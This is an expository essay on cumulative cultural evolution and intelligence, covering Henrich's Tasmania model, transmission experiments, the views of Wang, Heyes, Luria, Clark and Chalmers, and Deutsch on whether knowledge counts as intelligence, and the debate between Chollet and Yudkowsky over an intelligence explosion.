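Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower, and rising water cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and sewn canoes. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Over the same period, the Tasmanians' stone tools became slightly finer.

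About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans came. Henrich leaves out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise a given craft, and estimates that each craft had 800 to 1,000 learners. With 800 learners, a skill of difficulty 7 improves and one of difficulty 8 decays. That would be consistent with stone tools improving while bone tools disappeared. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so he shows only that his explanation is possible.

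Two comparisons count against the simpler explanation that the lost tools were not worth making in Tasmania's cold, wet climate, though they rest on very few cases. Henrich cites Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and offered similar food. People there used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on warm islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 groups of foragers.

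Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmania. They argue that the only artefact the Tasmanians certainly stopped making was the bone point, which takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They say the Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, an easy skill disappeared while harder ones survived, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich, however, describes the same canoes as crude rafts. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, which they leave for a separate paper. Tasmania is weaker evidence for the model than its fame suggests.

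Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best. In small societies, most studies find that children learn crafts mainly from their parents. If people copy only their parents, or whatever most others do, the size of the group stops mattering. Henrich had allowed for parents in his original paper. If people copy the best a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

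change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

so copying parents slows growth and decline alike but leaves the threshold where it was. Henrich and colleagues add that people in small societies usually learn from their parents first and later from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters.

This is a good answer about how people learn, but the formula makes it look more complete than it is. In the formula, the change is zero when p is zero, which means that copying a parent loses nothing. If children instead lose as much in copying a parent as in copying an expert, the change is −α + β(0.577 + p ln N). When p is one half, the number of learners needed for a skill with a difficulty of 7 then rises from 616 to about 380,000, which is more than any island of foragers had. Vaesen and colleagues add that a smaller group could make up for its losses by practising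 more, which the model leaves out.

Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that weighed population size against at least one other possible cause of complex tools, and population size mattered in only two. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had larger and more complex toolkits (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured total population, while the theory concerns how many people share what they know. A small band that trades widely may have more people to learn from than a large, isolated tribe.

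That defence is reasonable, because a poor measure is more likely to hide a real effect than to create one. But the positive results have other possible explanations. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who may produce complex tools simply because they practise one craft all day. Better tools can also feed more people, so they could be a cause of larger populations rather than a result.

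### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers set the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and a fishing net, the harder of the two tasks. Every player first watched a demonstration of both. The larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites further studies in which larger or partly connected groups built up more knowledge.

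But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the reverse for paper planes. Each participant saw planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distances increased over the generations only when participants saw one person's planes, and the improvement was about the same as when people practised alone. Participants who saw planes by more than one person may have had too much to remember, which kept them from picking out and copying the best parts. Having more people to learn from helps only if learners can tell who is best and take in what that person did.

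People copy the best performer when scores make it obvious who that is. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found that 86.7% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer they were shown. Their puzzle had a strategy that raised scores only after early losses, and in 14 of 15 all-human groups nobody found it in five generations. When the first generation included machine players that had discovered it, people in 9 of 15 groups kept passing it on after the machines were gone. Both kinds of group could select and retain a good strategy, but the all-human groups rarely discovered this one.

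### Do people need to understand what they improve?

In 2019 researchers in Lille tested whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it better. They asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on whether an uneven arrangement gave it a good start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had gone with each.

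The average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible 154. The researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Both the first and the fifth students got between four and five right on average. In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and a student who inherited a theory about one of the two effects tended to understand the other worse.

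The rival view is that individual reasoning drives the accumulation. Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, argue that researchers have concentrated on social skills, such as teaching and imitation, and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to reason about how objects work. According to *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a learner who reasons this way reconstructs a technique instead of copying it blindly. Someone who understands bows can make a good one after seeing a badly made one. In Henrich's model, this would mean a smaller α, and a group would need fewer learners to keep a difficult skill.

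In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's team in Lyon repeated the wheel experiment with a longer test of understanding and reported that understanding rose along with speed. The Lille test had only ten questions, so it could have missed a modest gain. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reproduced the Lille result. They argue that the task records what people do, not how they think, so it can't show which ability is responsible.

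Even the Lille students had some understanding of the wheel. Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, pointed out that they avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every way. Their understanding stayed poor, but it was enough to rule out most of the useless options. The experiment is good evidence that a technique can improve faster than people's understanding of it, but much weaker evidence that a technique could improve among people who understood nothing.

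Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, compared the two routes more directly. Each of their 400 participants had ten tries at placing eight guests in eight rooms to satisfy preferences that they had to discover. Some inherited a complete arrangement from the person before them, others only a rule about which two guests should be neighbours. Both kinds of help raised total scores, from an average of 5,156 points for people who started with nothing to 6,081 for those who inherited an arrangement and 5,959 for those who inherited a rule. But correct rules became more common over the generations only where people passed on rules. Perez and Derex had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a culture can improve either by keeping lucky finds or by coming to understand the problem, depending on what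 its members pass on.

What people pass on may depend on how quickly their environment changes. In an experiment reported in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), groups more often taught their successors a fixed procedure when conditions were stable, and goals and causes when conditions varied. This would explain why both sides can find good examples. A cook who prepares manioc in one valley benefits from following the steps, while knowing the reasons for them helps after a move to a new valley.

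Reasons also matter when a method can't be improved any further. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* illustrates this with the chimpanzees' spears. Biting crushes and dampens the wood, which limits how sharp a spear can get, even if the chimpanzee bites and copies perfectly. Making a sharper spear requires trying another way of shaping wood, and faithful copying doesn't supply that idea.

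But people's ideas about how things work can also hold a culture back. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest. When all the plants were grey, scores rose over four generations. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the flowers, at about five times the cost of the best solution, and scores did not clearly improve. Participants also tried fewer different solutions when they had an attractive theory. In both versions they usually learned from the highest scorer available, so copying successful people was not enough to keep solutions improving.

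### From a civilisation to a single mind

The developmental view has to connect the growth of cultures to the growth of one mind. Henrich's model helps somewhat, because its equation doesn't require N separate people. A potter who makes 800 bowls, picks out the best and tries to repeat it follows the same procedure, where α is the skill she loses when repeating her own best work. For the analogy to hold, a mind has to vary its attempts, recognise the better ones and keep them long enough to build on. The injured doctor, who forgets each new case by the next day, could not do this. Many copies of one AI model might be able to if they shared their results, and some researchers already run simulated cultures of AI agents.

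The analogy also needs the same kind of thing to grow in both cases. In Henrich's model, people can make far better nets after ten generations without being any better at learning. In the Lille chains, the fifth students built faster wheels than the first but understood them no better. Both strongly support the claim that much of a person's intelligence is in her culture. François Chollet appeals to civilisation in a similar way when he argues that no single mind could improve itself explosively. But the model and the experiment give little support to the claim that intelligence is the continuing learning itself. The growth of a culture is growth in general intelligence only if general intelligence includes accumulated knowledge.

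A culture's knowledge is spread across many people. Nobody in a modern country knows how to make everything in her own kitchen, and the people who know the parts may never meet. A girl of seven doesn't have to relearn what she knew at six, but each generation has to copy the culture's knowledge again, because the people who hold it die and their successors start from nothing.

A child begins life with a brain that evolution has prepared, and she learns to walk and talk in much the same order as other children. A culture has no comparable beginning, since it grows out of earlier cultures, and it develops on no inherited timetable. If Henrich is right about Tasmania, a culture can even lose skills because a rising sea cuts its people off from others, though nothing is wrong with any of its learners.

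A culture also has no adult stage. In Henrich's equation, skill rises by the same amount in every generation as long as α, β and N stay the same and N is above the threshold. In the mutualism model of a single mind, growth eventually levels off. A particular technique can reach a limit, as biting does for making spears, but people can then start on another, and there will be new people to do it. A village can keep improving its nets for a thousand years even if every net-maker in it stops learning at thirty. We therefore can't infer that a mind never finishes maturing from the fact that civilisation never stops learning, because a group can have properties that its members lack.

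## Is accumulated knowledge part of intelligence or only something intelligence uses?

A girl born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as a girl born today. She never saw writing or a wheel, and nobody she knew could have explained why people fall ill. But if she had been raised from birth in modern Oslo, she would probably have learned to read at six and to drive at eighteen. Nobody can run that experiment, but something close to it has happened. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and of Europeans lived apart for around 50,000 years, and children from both groups now learn algebra in the same classrooms. The ability to learn algebra is very unlikely to have evolved twice, so it is probably older than the split.

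Many critics of the developmental view hold that knowledge is only something intelligence uses. They argue that if a baby from 8000 BC would do as well at a modern school as anyone else, then 10,000 years of progress has given people more to learn without making them better learners. A library's readers don't become more intelligent when it buys a book, and these critics think the same is true of people whose culture gains knowledge. They also expect people to be able to do much more now, because the same ability achieves more when it has more knowledge to work with, so modern achievements are not evidence against their view.

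However, the argument compares newborns, whose brains show only what they could become, so its implications for adults are less clear. Schooling raises scores even on fluid tests, so the girl from 8000 BC would probably have scored lower on such a test as an adult than if she had grown up in Oslo. Either the tests partly measure something besides intelligence, or growing up in Oslo would have made her more intelligent. We can't tell which from the brain she was born with.

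### Wang's fixed core

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) separates intelligence from knowledge more carefully by defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has insufficient knowledge when it doesn't already know a procedure that would solve its problem, and insufficient resources when it lacks the time or memory to carry the procedure out. An intelligent system must still answer while the answer is useful, accept new kinds of problem, and make its best guess from past experience, revising that guess as it gains more experience. On this definition, a program that always gives the same answer to the same question has no intelligence, however hard the question is.

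Wang denies that intelligence matures, even though he defines it in terms of adaptation, a process that never finishes. His AI system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), shows why. A programmer writes its inference rules and the routines for dividing its attention among tasks, and these stay mostly fixed throughout its life. NARS gets most of its beliefs, goals and skills from experience and can revise them at any time.

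Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes an intelligent system that starts with a core and perhaps some ready-made memories. A tutor controls what it experiences until it is mature enough to learn on its own. Its intelligence comes from the core and is innate, fixed and general. Everything else contributes to what Wang calls capability, which grows, is mostly acquired, and is specific to particular subjects. Neither can replace the other. A fully intelligent system with a chaotic education may never do anything useful, and education usually can't make up for a defect in the core.

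Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommends building a general-purpose child and letting it grow into a special-purpose adult. The proposal resembles Turing's child machine, and Wang cites Turing for it, but it nearly reverses the developmental view because his learner becomes more useful and less general as it grows up. His definition also implies that knowledge reduces the need for intelligence. A doctor who has learned the standard treatment for a disease can follow it without adapting, whereas the first doctor to see the disease had to improvise.

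In NARS, the boundary between intelligence and capability is clear because Wang built it into the program, and anyone can look up which parts never change. Nobody has found such a boundary in a brain, where a skill learned at six can affect how a person learns everything afterwards. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, if everything else is equal, a system is more intelligent than another if it adapts faster, uses its resources more efficiently or can take in more forms of information. Someone who learns to read can take in a new form of information, and she will adapt faster to a strange city than someone who can't read the signs. By Wang's own standards, reading seems to have made her more intelligent, which is awkward for his distinction between intelligence and capability.

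Wang could answer that the comparison is fair only between systems with the same experience, so it compares their cores. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim that education can't raise intelligence true by definition, so no discovery about schooling could count against it.

Other definitions give knowledge a larger role. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would better fit how people describe animals and human experts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and doubt that anyone can measure it on a single scale. They cite the deep sea as a place where most human plans would fail, but people with the right knowledge now work there in submarines. Under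 a definition like this, a modern engineer could easily have more general intelligence than a hunter from 8000 BC with an equally good brain.

### Heyes's mills

The critics and Wang both treat what culture supplies as material for an ability that people already have. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, disagrees. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that culture changes both what people think about, which she calls the grist, and the mental machinery they think with, which she calls the mill.

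Heyes's clearest case is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for reading. Literate people develop one through years of demonstration, correction and encouragement from others. Heyes makes the same argument about imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and feel), and calls these "cognitive gadgets". On her account, genes provide only a starter kit, which includes a high tolerance for other people, a newborn's preference for faces and voices, and stronger general powers of learning and self-control than other apes have.

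Heyes's argument about imitation shows how a gadget might form. When a boy copies a man who puts his hands behind his back, the man's movement looks nothing like what the boy sees or feels as he makes it himself. Many psychologists assumed that babies are born with a mechanism for matching the two. Heyes thinks children learn the match, for instance by watching their own hands as they move them. A large 2016 study tested newborns on 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Adults don't normally copy robots, but after a short training session in which a robot's movements accompany their own, they copy robots as readily as people.

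If Heyes is right, the story of the girl in Oslo shows only that she could have acquired a modern reader's way of thinking, not that she had it in 8000 BC. VoxEU's *Cognitive engineers, not choice architects* quotes a passage from Heyes's book about a disaster that leaves only a small, isolated group of people alive. If ways of thinking are inborn, the group will lose some knowledge, but every new baby will still have the machinery for thinking. If they are gadgets, the group could lose that machinery too.

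Language is the hardest case for her. In the late 1970s, deaf children who shared no sign language came together at new schools in Nicaragua, and within a few years they had created one. This suggests that children bring more to language than a general ability to learn. But evidence from the same community supports her view of mindreading. The earliest signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and as adults they were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved after they learned more of those signs.

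Critics also cite twin studies that find genetic influence on imitation and mindreading. This is a weaker objection, because differences in reading skill are also highly heritable among children who all go to school, and nobody thinks reading evolved by natural selection.

### What reading and counting change

Learning to read changes the brain. In a trial described in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or in spoken language, and the two groups' visual areas changed in different ways. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* reports that six months of lessons strengthened connections between visual areas and deeper parts of the brain in adults who had been unable to read.

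But all learning changes the brain, even learning a phone number, so a change in the brain can't show whether someone has gained a new mental ability or only new knowledge. Schooling also doesn't seem to enlarge the brain's machinery in any simple way. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a comparison of men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight, which found no difference in the number of neurons in the part of the brain examined.

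Learning to read seems to improve abilities other than reading. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked illiterate Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a made-up word. Most of them couldn't do it, whereas people from similar backgrounds who had learned to read as adults usually could. A later study found that Chinese adults who could read only characters had the same difficulty, while those who had also learned an alphabet did not. People who learn an alphabet apparently also learn to hear words as strings of separate sounds, which is a new but narrow way of thinking. *Do illiterates have illusions?* (Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues, 2021) cites wider benefits from learning to read, including better verbal memory, better face recognition and higher scores on abstract pattern tests.

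The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no word for any exact number, not even "one", according to a 2008 paper by Michael Frank and colleagues. The researchers set out spools of thread and asked people to put down the same number of balloons. People did this almost perfectly when they could see the spools, but their answers became approximate when the researchers dropped the spools one by one into a can. The Pirahã evidently understood what it meant for two groups to match exactly, but couldn't keep an exact number in mind.

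Frank and colleagues gave the same tasks to English-speaking Americans while having them repeat a stream of speech, which kept them from counting under their breath. The Americans also fell back on estimates. This suggests that number words work rather like a mental pencil and paper, letting people do far more without changing their underlying sense of quantity.

The evidence is mixed. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found that Pirahã in another village made mistakes even with the objects in view, and suspected that the people Frank tested had practised with invented number words. In another study, Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have few number words remembered and added small numbers of counters as well as English-speaking children did. So number words are a good way to keep track of quantities, but perhaps not the only one.

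### Luria in Uzbekistan

If culture supplies ways of thinking, some of them should be more general than hearing sounds or counting. The best-known evidence for this comes from Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who worked with Vygotsky. In the early 1930s he went to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the state was setting up schools and collective farms. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes how his team talked to people in tea houses and around campfires and worked the tests into the conversation as riddles. They compared two illiterate groups, peasants and secluded women, with collective-farm workers, women training to run kindergartens and students at a teachers' school.

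One riddle used drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. Luria wanted people to leave out the log, since the others are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who couldn't read, insisted all four belonged together because tools are useless without wood. When Luria's team told him that another man had left out the log, Rakmat supposed the man had plenty of firewood. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted the objects by category.

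In another riddle, all bears in the far north are white, and Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. People were asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager would not answer, saying that he had only ever seen a black bear and could speak only about things he had seen. When a younger man said the bears would be white, the villager replied, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!" People who had been to school gave the expected answer at once. Luria concluded that reasoning from premises one hasn't checked is a product of culture, and that people can acquire it quickly when their way of life changes.

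Michael Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English translation of Luria's study, offers another explanation, that school teaches people to apply ways of thinking they already have to the odd situation of a test. The villager's refusal supports this, because it was itself good reasoning. He spoke only of what he had seen, and he hadn't seen these bears, so he had nothing to say about them. He also had reasons to be careful with strangers who arrived during forced collectivisation.

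A later experiment favours Cole. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005) reports that adults who had never been to school relied on their own experience, as Luria's peasants had, when researchers gave them a minimal prompt. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, they reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. One sentence of instruction can't have given them the ability to deduce, so it must have made clear that they were meant to reason from the premises rather than from experience.

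Luria's schooled groups had also learned some reading and taken on new kinds of work, so he couldn't tell whether schooling, reading or work had made the difference. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated reading from schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who invented their own script. Many Vai learn it outside school. In a 1981 book on the project, they reported that knowing the script did not generally improve abstract reasoning, though it helped with tasks that resembled reading or writing a letter. Schooling made more difference, especially to how well people explained their answers.

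Some of Luria's other findings have held up less well. He reported that people who couldn't read hardly ever saw optical illusions. Arunkumar and colleagues tested 161 people in Chennai, from nonreaders to fluent readers, and found no sign that literacy made a difference. They included control pictures without the illusion because people who are confused by the test and guess will sometimes seem not to have been fooled. They also criticize Luria for giving too little detail about his methods, and cite Russian scholars who doubt his results. His finding about unfamiliar premises is better supported, since other researchers have replicated it.

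Even on Cole's reading, these people learned something valuable at school. The habit of setting aside what one knows and following an argument to its conclusion is useful in mathematics, law and science. It may also explain part of the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* notes that James Flynn drew on Luria's work. Flynn imagined asking an American in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common, and being told that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A test would give full marks only for saying that both are mammals. Someone who learns to give that answer has acquired a method, rather than a better brain or just another fact about rabbits. Much of the disagreement between Heyes and Wang is about whether methods count as intelligence.

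### The mind outside the head

A child who has learned to read or count carries the skill in her head, but most of a culture's knowledge stays outside anyone's head, in books and instruments. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that things outside the head can still be part of a person's mind. They imagined two people going to an exhibition in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down everything he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered it. Their reason is that if something in a brain did the notebook's job, we would call it memory.

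Clark and Chalmers extend the mind to only some of the things a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies since he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it without checking, and wrote down its contents because he once accepted them. If the doctor whose injury stopped her from forming new memories wrote up each new case and used her notes as Otto uses his, Clark and Chalmers could say that she was still learning.

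Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that something can be causally coupled to a mind without being part of it. A kidney can't filter blood unless a heart pumps it, but no filtering happens in the heart. In the same way, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook at every step while all of it happens in his brain. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks. For example, people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, and tend to fit new information to what they already believe.

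Clark replies that he never meant that the notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is part of a mind because of what it does in the whole system. This answers the charge that he confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, but it doesn't show that the notebook's role is similar enough to a memory's. The notebook qualifies if all that matters is that stored information guides what a person does, but not if the detailed workings of human memory matter. Experiments on memory can't decide between these standards, because both sides already agree on how notebooks and brains work.

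Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about the extended mind, their argument gives the developmental view only limited support. A well-used notebook would be part of someone's mind, and a phone might be, but a national library would not, because its readers don't carry it around, haven't accepted most of its contents and often have good reason to check them. To say that civilisation as a whole has become more intelligent, one has to make the much bigger claim that civilisation is itself a thinking system.

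### Deutsch's jump

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the ability to understand things doesn't grow, either inside the head or outside it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. In his view, a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and if it has it, only its knowledge can grow, without limit. People still differ in the speed and memory of their brains and in the ideas they hold, but Deutsch thinks that anyone can in principle understand any idea that someone else can.

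Deutsch compares this to the history of numerals. The Romans needed new symbols as their numbers got larger, so any fixed set of symbols would run out. In the Indian system, a digit's position determines its value, so ten digits can represent every whole number. Slightly improving Roman numerals would not have brought them halfway to this universality. A small change in the rules turned a limited system into a universal one, and he thinks something similar happened when our ancestors became able to create explanations.

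On Deutsch's account, the girl from 8000 BC was a universal explainer too, so he needs to explain why people with her abilities made so little progress for so long. He answers that most early societies used creativity to keep things as they were. Children needed it to work out what the adults around them were doing and why, and then to do the same. This fits the slow pace of early technology, but it would be hard to test, because a society that used its creativity only to preserve traditions would leave much the same remains as one with little creativity.

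Deutsch's argument for a sudden jump relies heavily on analogy. Mathematicians can say exactly what a numeral system needs in order to represent every number, but Deutsch admits that nobody can do the same for the ability to create explanations, so it is hard to know whether that ability has a threshold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a definition on which general intelligence is a matter of degree, with no definite threshold. An ability can also be universal in principle and still improve in ways that matter. A woman might need 300 years to understand quantum mechanics by her own methods, but only three with a good notation. Calling her a universal explainer in both cases leaves out most of what she would want to know.

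The example of numerals could also support Heyes's view. An invention turned numerals from a limited system into a universal one, and children then learned the new system from other people, with the brains they already had. If methods of thought can make a similar jump, the ability to create explanations might have begun as something people learned from one another. It could then have arrived suddenly and still be cultural.

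These positions locate the growth of the last 10,000 years in different places:

| Position | The learner | Its methods | Its knowledge | The wider system | Has intelligence itself matured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-brain objection | Unchanged at birth | Grown, but counted as knowledge | Grown | Grown, as a resource | No |
| Wang | Fixed core | Grown, as capability | Grown, as capability | A source of education and tools | No |
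| Heyes | Much the same genetic starter kit | Grown | Grown | Passes on both methods and knowledge | Yes, if it includes learned ways of thinking |
| Clark and Chalmers | Can include reliable tools | Partly outside the head | Partly outside the head | Grown, but mostly outside any one mind | Yes, if it belongs to a person together with her tools |
| Deutsch | Universal since the jump | Grown, as knowledge | Grown, with no limit | Grown, once societies stopped suppressing change | No |

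## Does dependence on civilisation limit what a single mind can do?

If people owe most of their abilities to methods and knowledge they inherited, a better brain might achieve little until the inheritance improved as well. François Chollet drew this conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AIs designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far ahead of us. Chollet thinks this can't happen. His argument runs roughly as follows:

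1. A mind is intelligent only in relation to particular problems, a body and surroundings.
2. Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence.
3. Most human problem-solving ability is in civilisation, in things such as books, computers and science, and not in brains.
4. Therefore no single mind, however good its brain, can get far ahead of the civilisation around it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky believes an explosion is possible, but in the reply he tries only to show that Chollet's arguments don't rule it out.

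### Coin tosses and octopuses

Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, if every possible sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, a run of 1,000 heads is as likely to be followed by a tail as by another head, and no method of prediction can be right more than half the time on average.

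Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in a world like that. In ours, a coin that has landed heads 1,000 times is probably biased. Laplace's rule of succession makes use of this. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and after M heads and N tails it puts the probability of another head at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who knew the coin's bias in advance would predict better at first, but the rule soon does almost as well, whatever the bias is. The rule can't use some patterns, though. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its probability of heads settles at about one third, whereas a person soon knows what comes next. In a world with patterns, then, a person's way of predicting is more general than Laplace's rule, which is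 more general than assuming one fixed bias, so Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here.

Chollet also imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. He doubted that it would survive for more than a few days, because human brains come prepared for hands and a moving head. Yudkowsky thinks people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aircraft, and that an AI that took three days to master such a body would have lost very little. A mind needs some experience of its surroundings. But Chollet's conclusion holds only if it needs a great deal of experience or takes decades to get it, and the octopus example can't establish either claim.

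### Children without culture

Chollet cites feral children, who grow up in the wild, "become effectively animals" and can't learn language when they return. Yudkowsky accepts the cases but disputes Chollet's conclusion. A child's visual cortex, which processes sight, doesn't develop well without light, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Every ancestral child grew up with light, so a visual cortex that relied on it could evolve. If a tenth of children had spent their childhoods in darkness, the visual cortex might have evolved to develop without light, perhaps with the eye sending the brain made-up shapes to practise on. Children have also always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that develops without them. An engineer might still be able to build one, just as engineers build wheels, though no animal has wheels for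 legs.

The cases of children who reportedly grew up with little human contact are weaker evidence than either argument needs. Chollet called the evidence "relatively scarce". Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800, learned to recognise some written words but hardly ever spoke. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether his parents had abandoned him because he was disabled. The story of Amala and Kamala, two Indian girls who supposedly lived with wolves, comes almost entirely from the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later investigators doubted him. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her shut in a room until she was thirteen, had also been beaten and badly fed for years. She later learned many words but little grammar.

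These feral children lacked food, safety and affection as well as culture, and nobody knows what they would have been like in an ordinary home. Better evidence suggests a less extreme conclusion. The Romanian children who stayed in institutions scored far below other children but clearly had human intelligence, though they were around adults who spoke. The deaf children in Nicaragua inherited no shared language and created one. Children evidently need other people, but cases of feral children can't show how much culture those people must already have.

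### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a mind can do without knowledge built up over generations comes from the board game Go. Go masters learn as children from older players and from records of past games. Even the most talented person would lose to a professional if they had to work out the strategy alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo also started from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. It played against itself, adjusting its weights to get better at choosing moves and predicting the winner, and within three days it was far better than any human player.

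AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, by DeepMind's count. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero seems to have learned much less from each game than a person does, and to have made up for it by playing much faster. Its short training time is therefore not evidence that a mind needs little experience, because AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous amount and got it in days.

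Learning from self-play works only where experience is easy to generate. A Go program can try any move, compute the exact position that follows and always determine who won. A medical researcher has no equivalent simulator of the human body. If she wants to know whether a drug prevents dementia, she has to give it to people and wait for years, however quickly she thinks. She also has to decide which questions are worth asking, whereas AlphaGo Zero's developers chose the game it would learn.

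Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and other kinds of thinking. He says human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since we had no aliens to learn from. But this took thousands of years, partly because people couldn't speed up the harvests, voyages and illnesses they learned from. Chollet's conclusion is false for Go and probably for any other subject with exact rules and a reliable way to score each attempt, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't show whether it is true of medicine.

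### Is the brain the bottleneck?

Chollet also argued that if our brains were what held us back, people with the highest IQs would solve problems no one else can and gain extraordinary power, but mostly they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was rather sad.

Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for us to learn much from this. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and he couldn't have had a complex new ability that other people lacked. Suppose such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour them strongly, so any complex machinery in the brain must be shared by nearly everyone. This is a good reason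 not to use human geniuses to infer the limits of machines.

Yudkowsky's example of one mind beating many is less convincing. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly because speech is a slow way to connect them. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so his win doesn't show what a single mind could do without that tradition.

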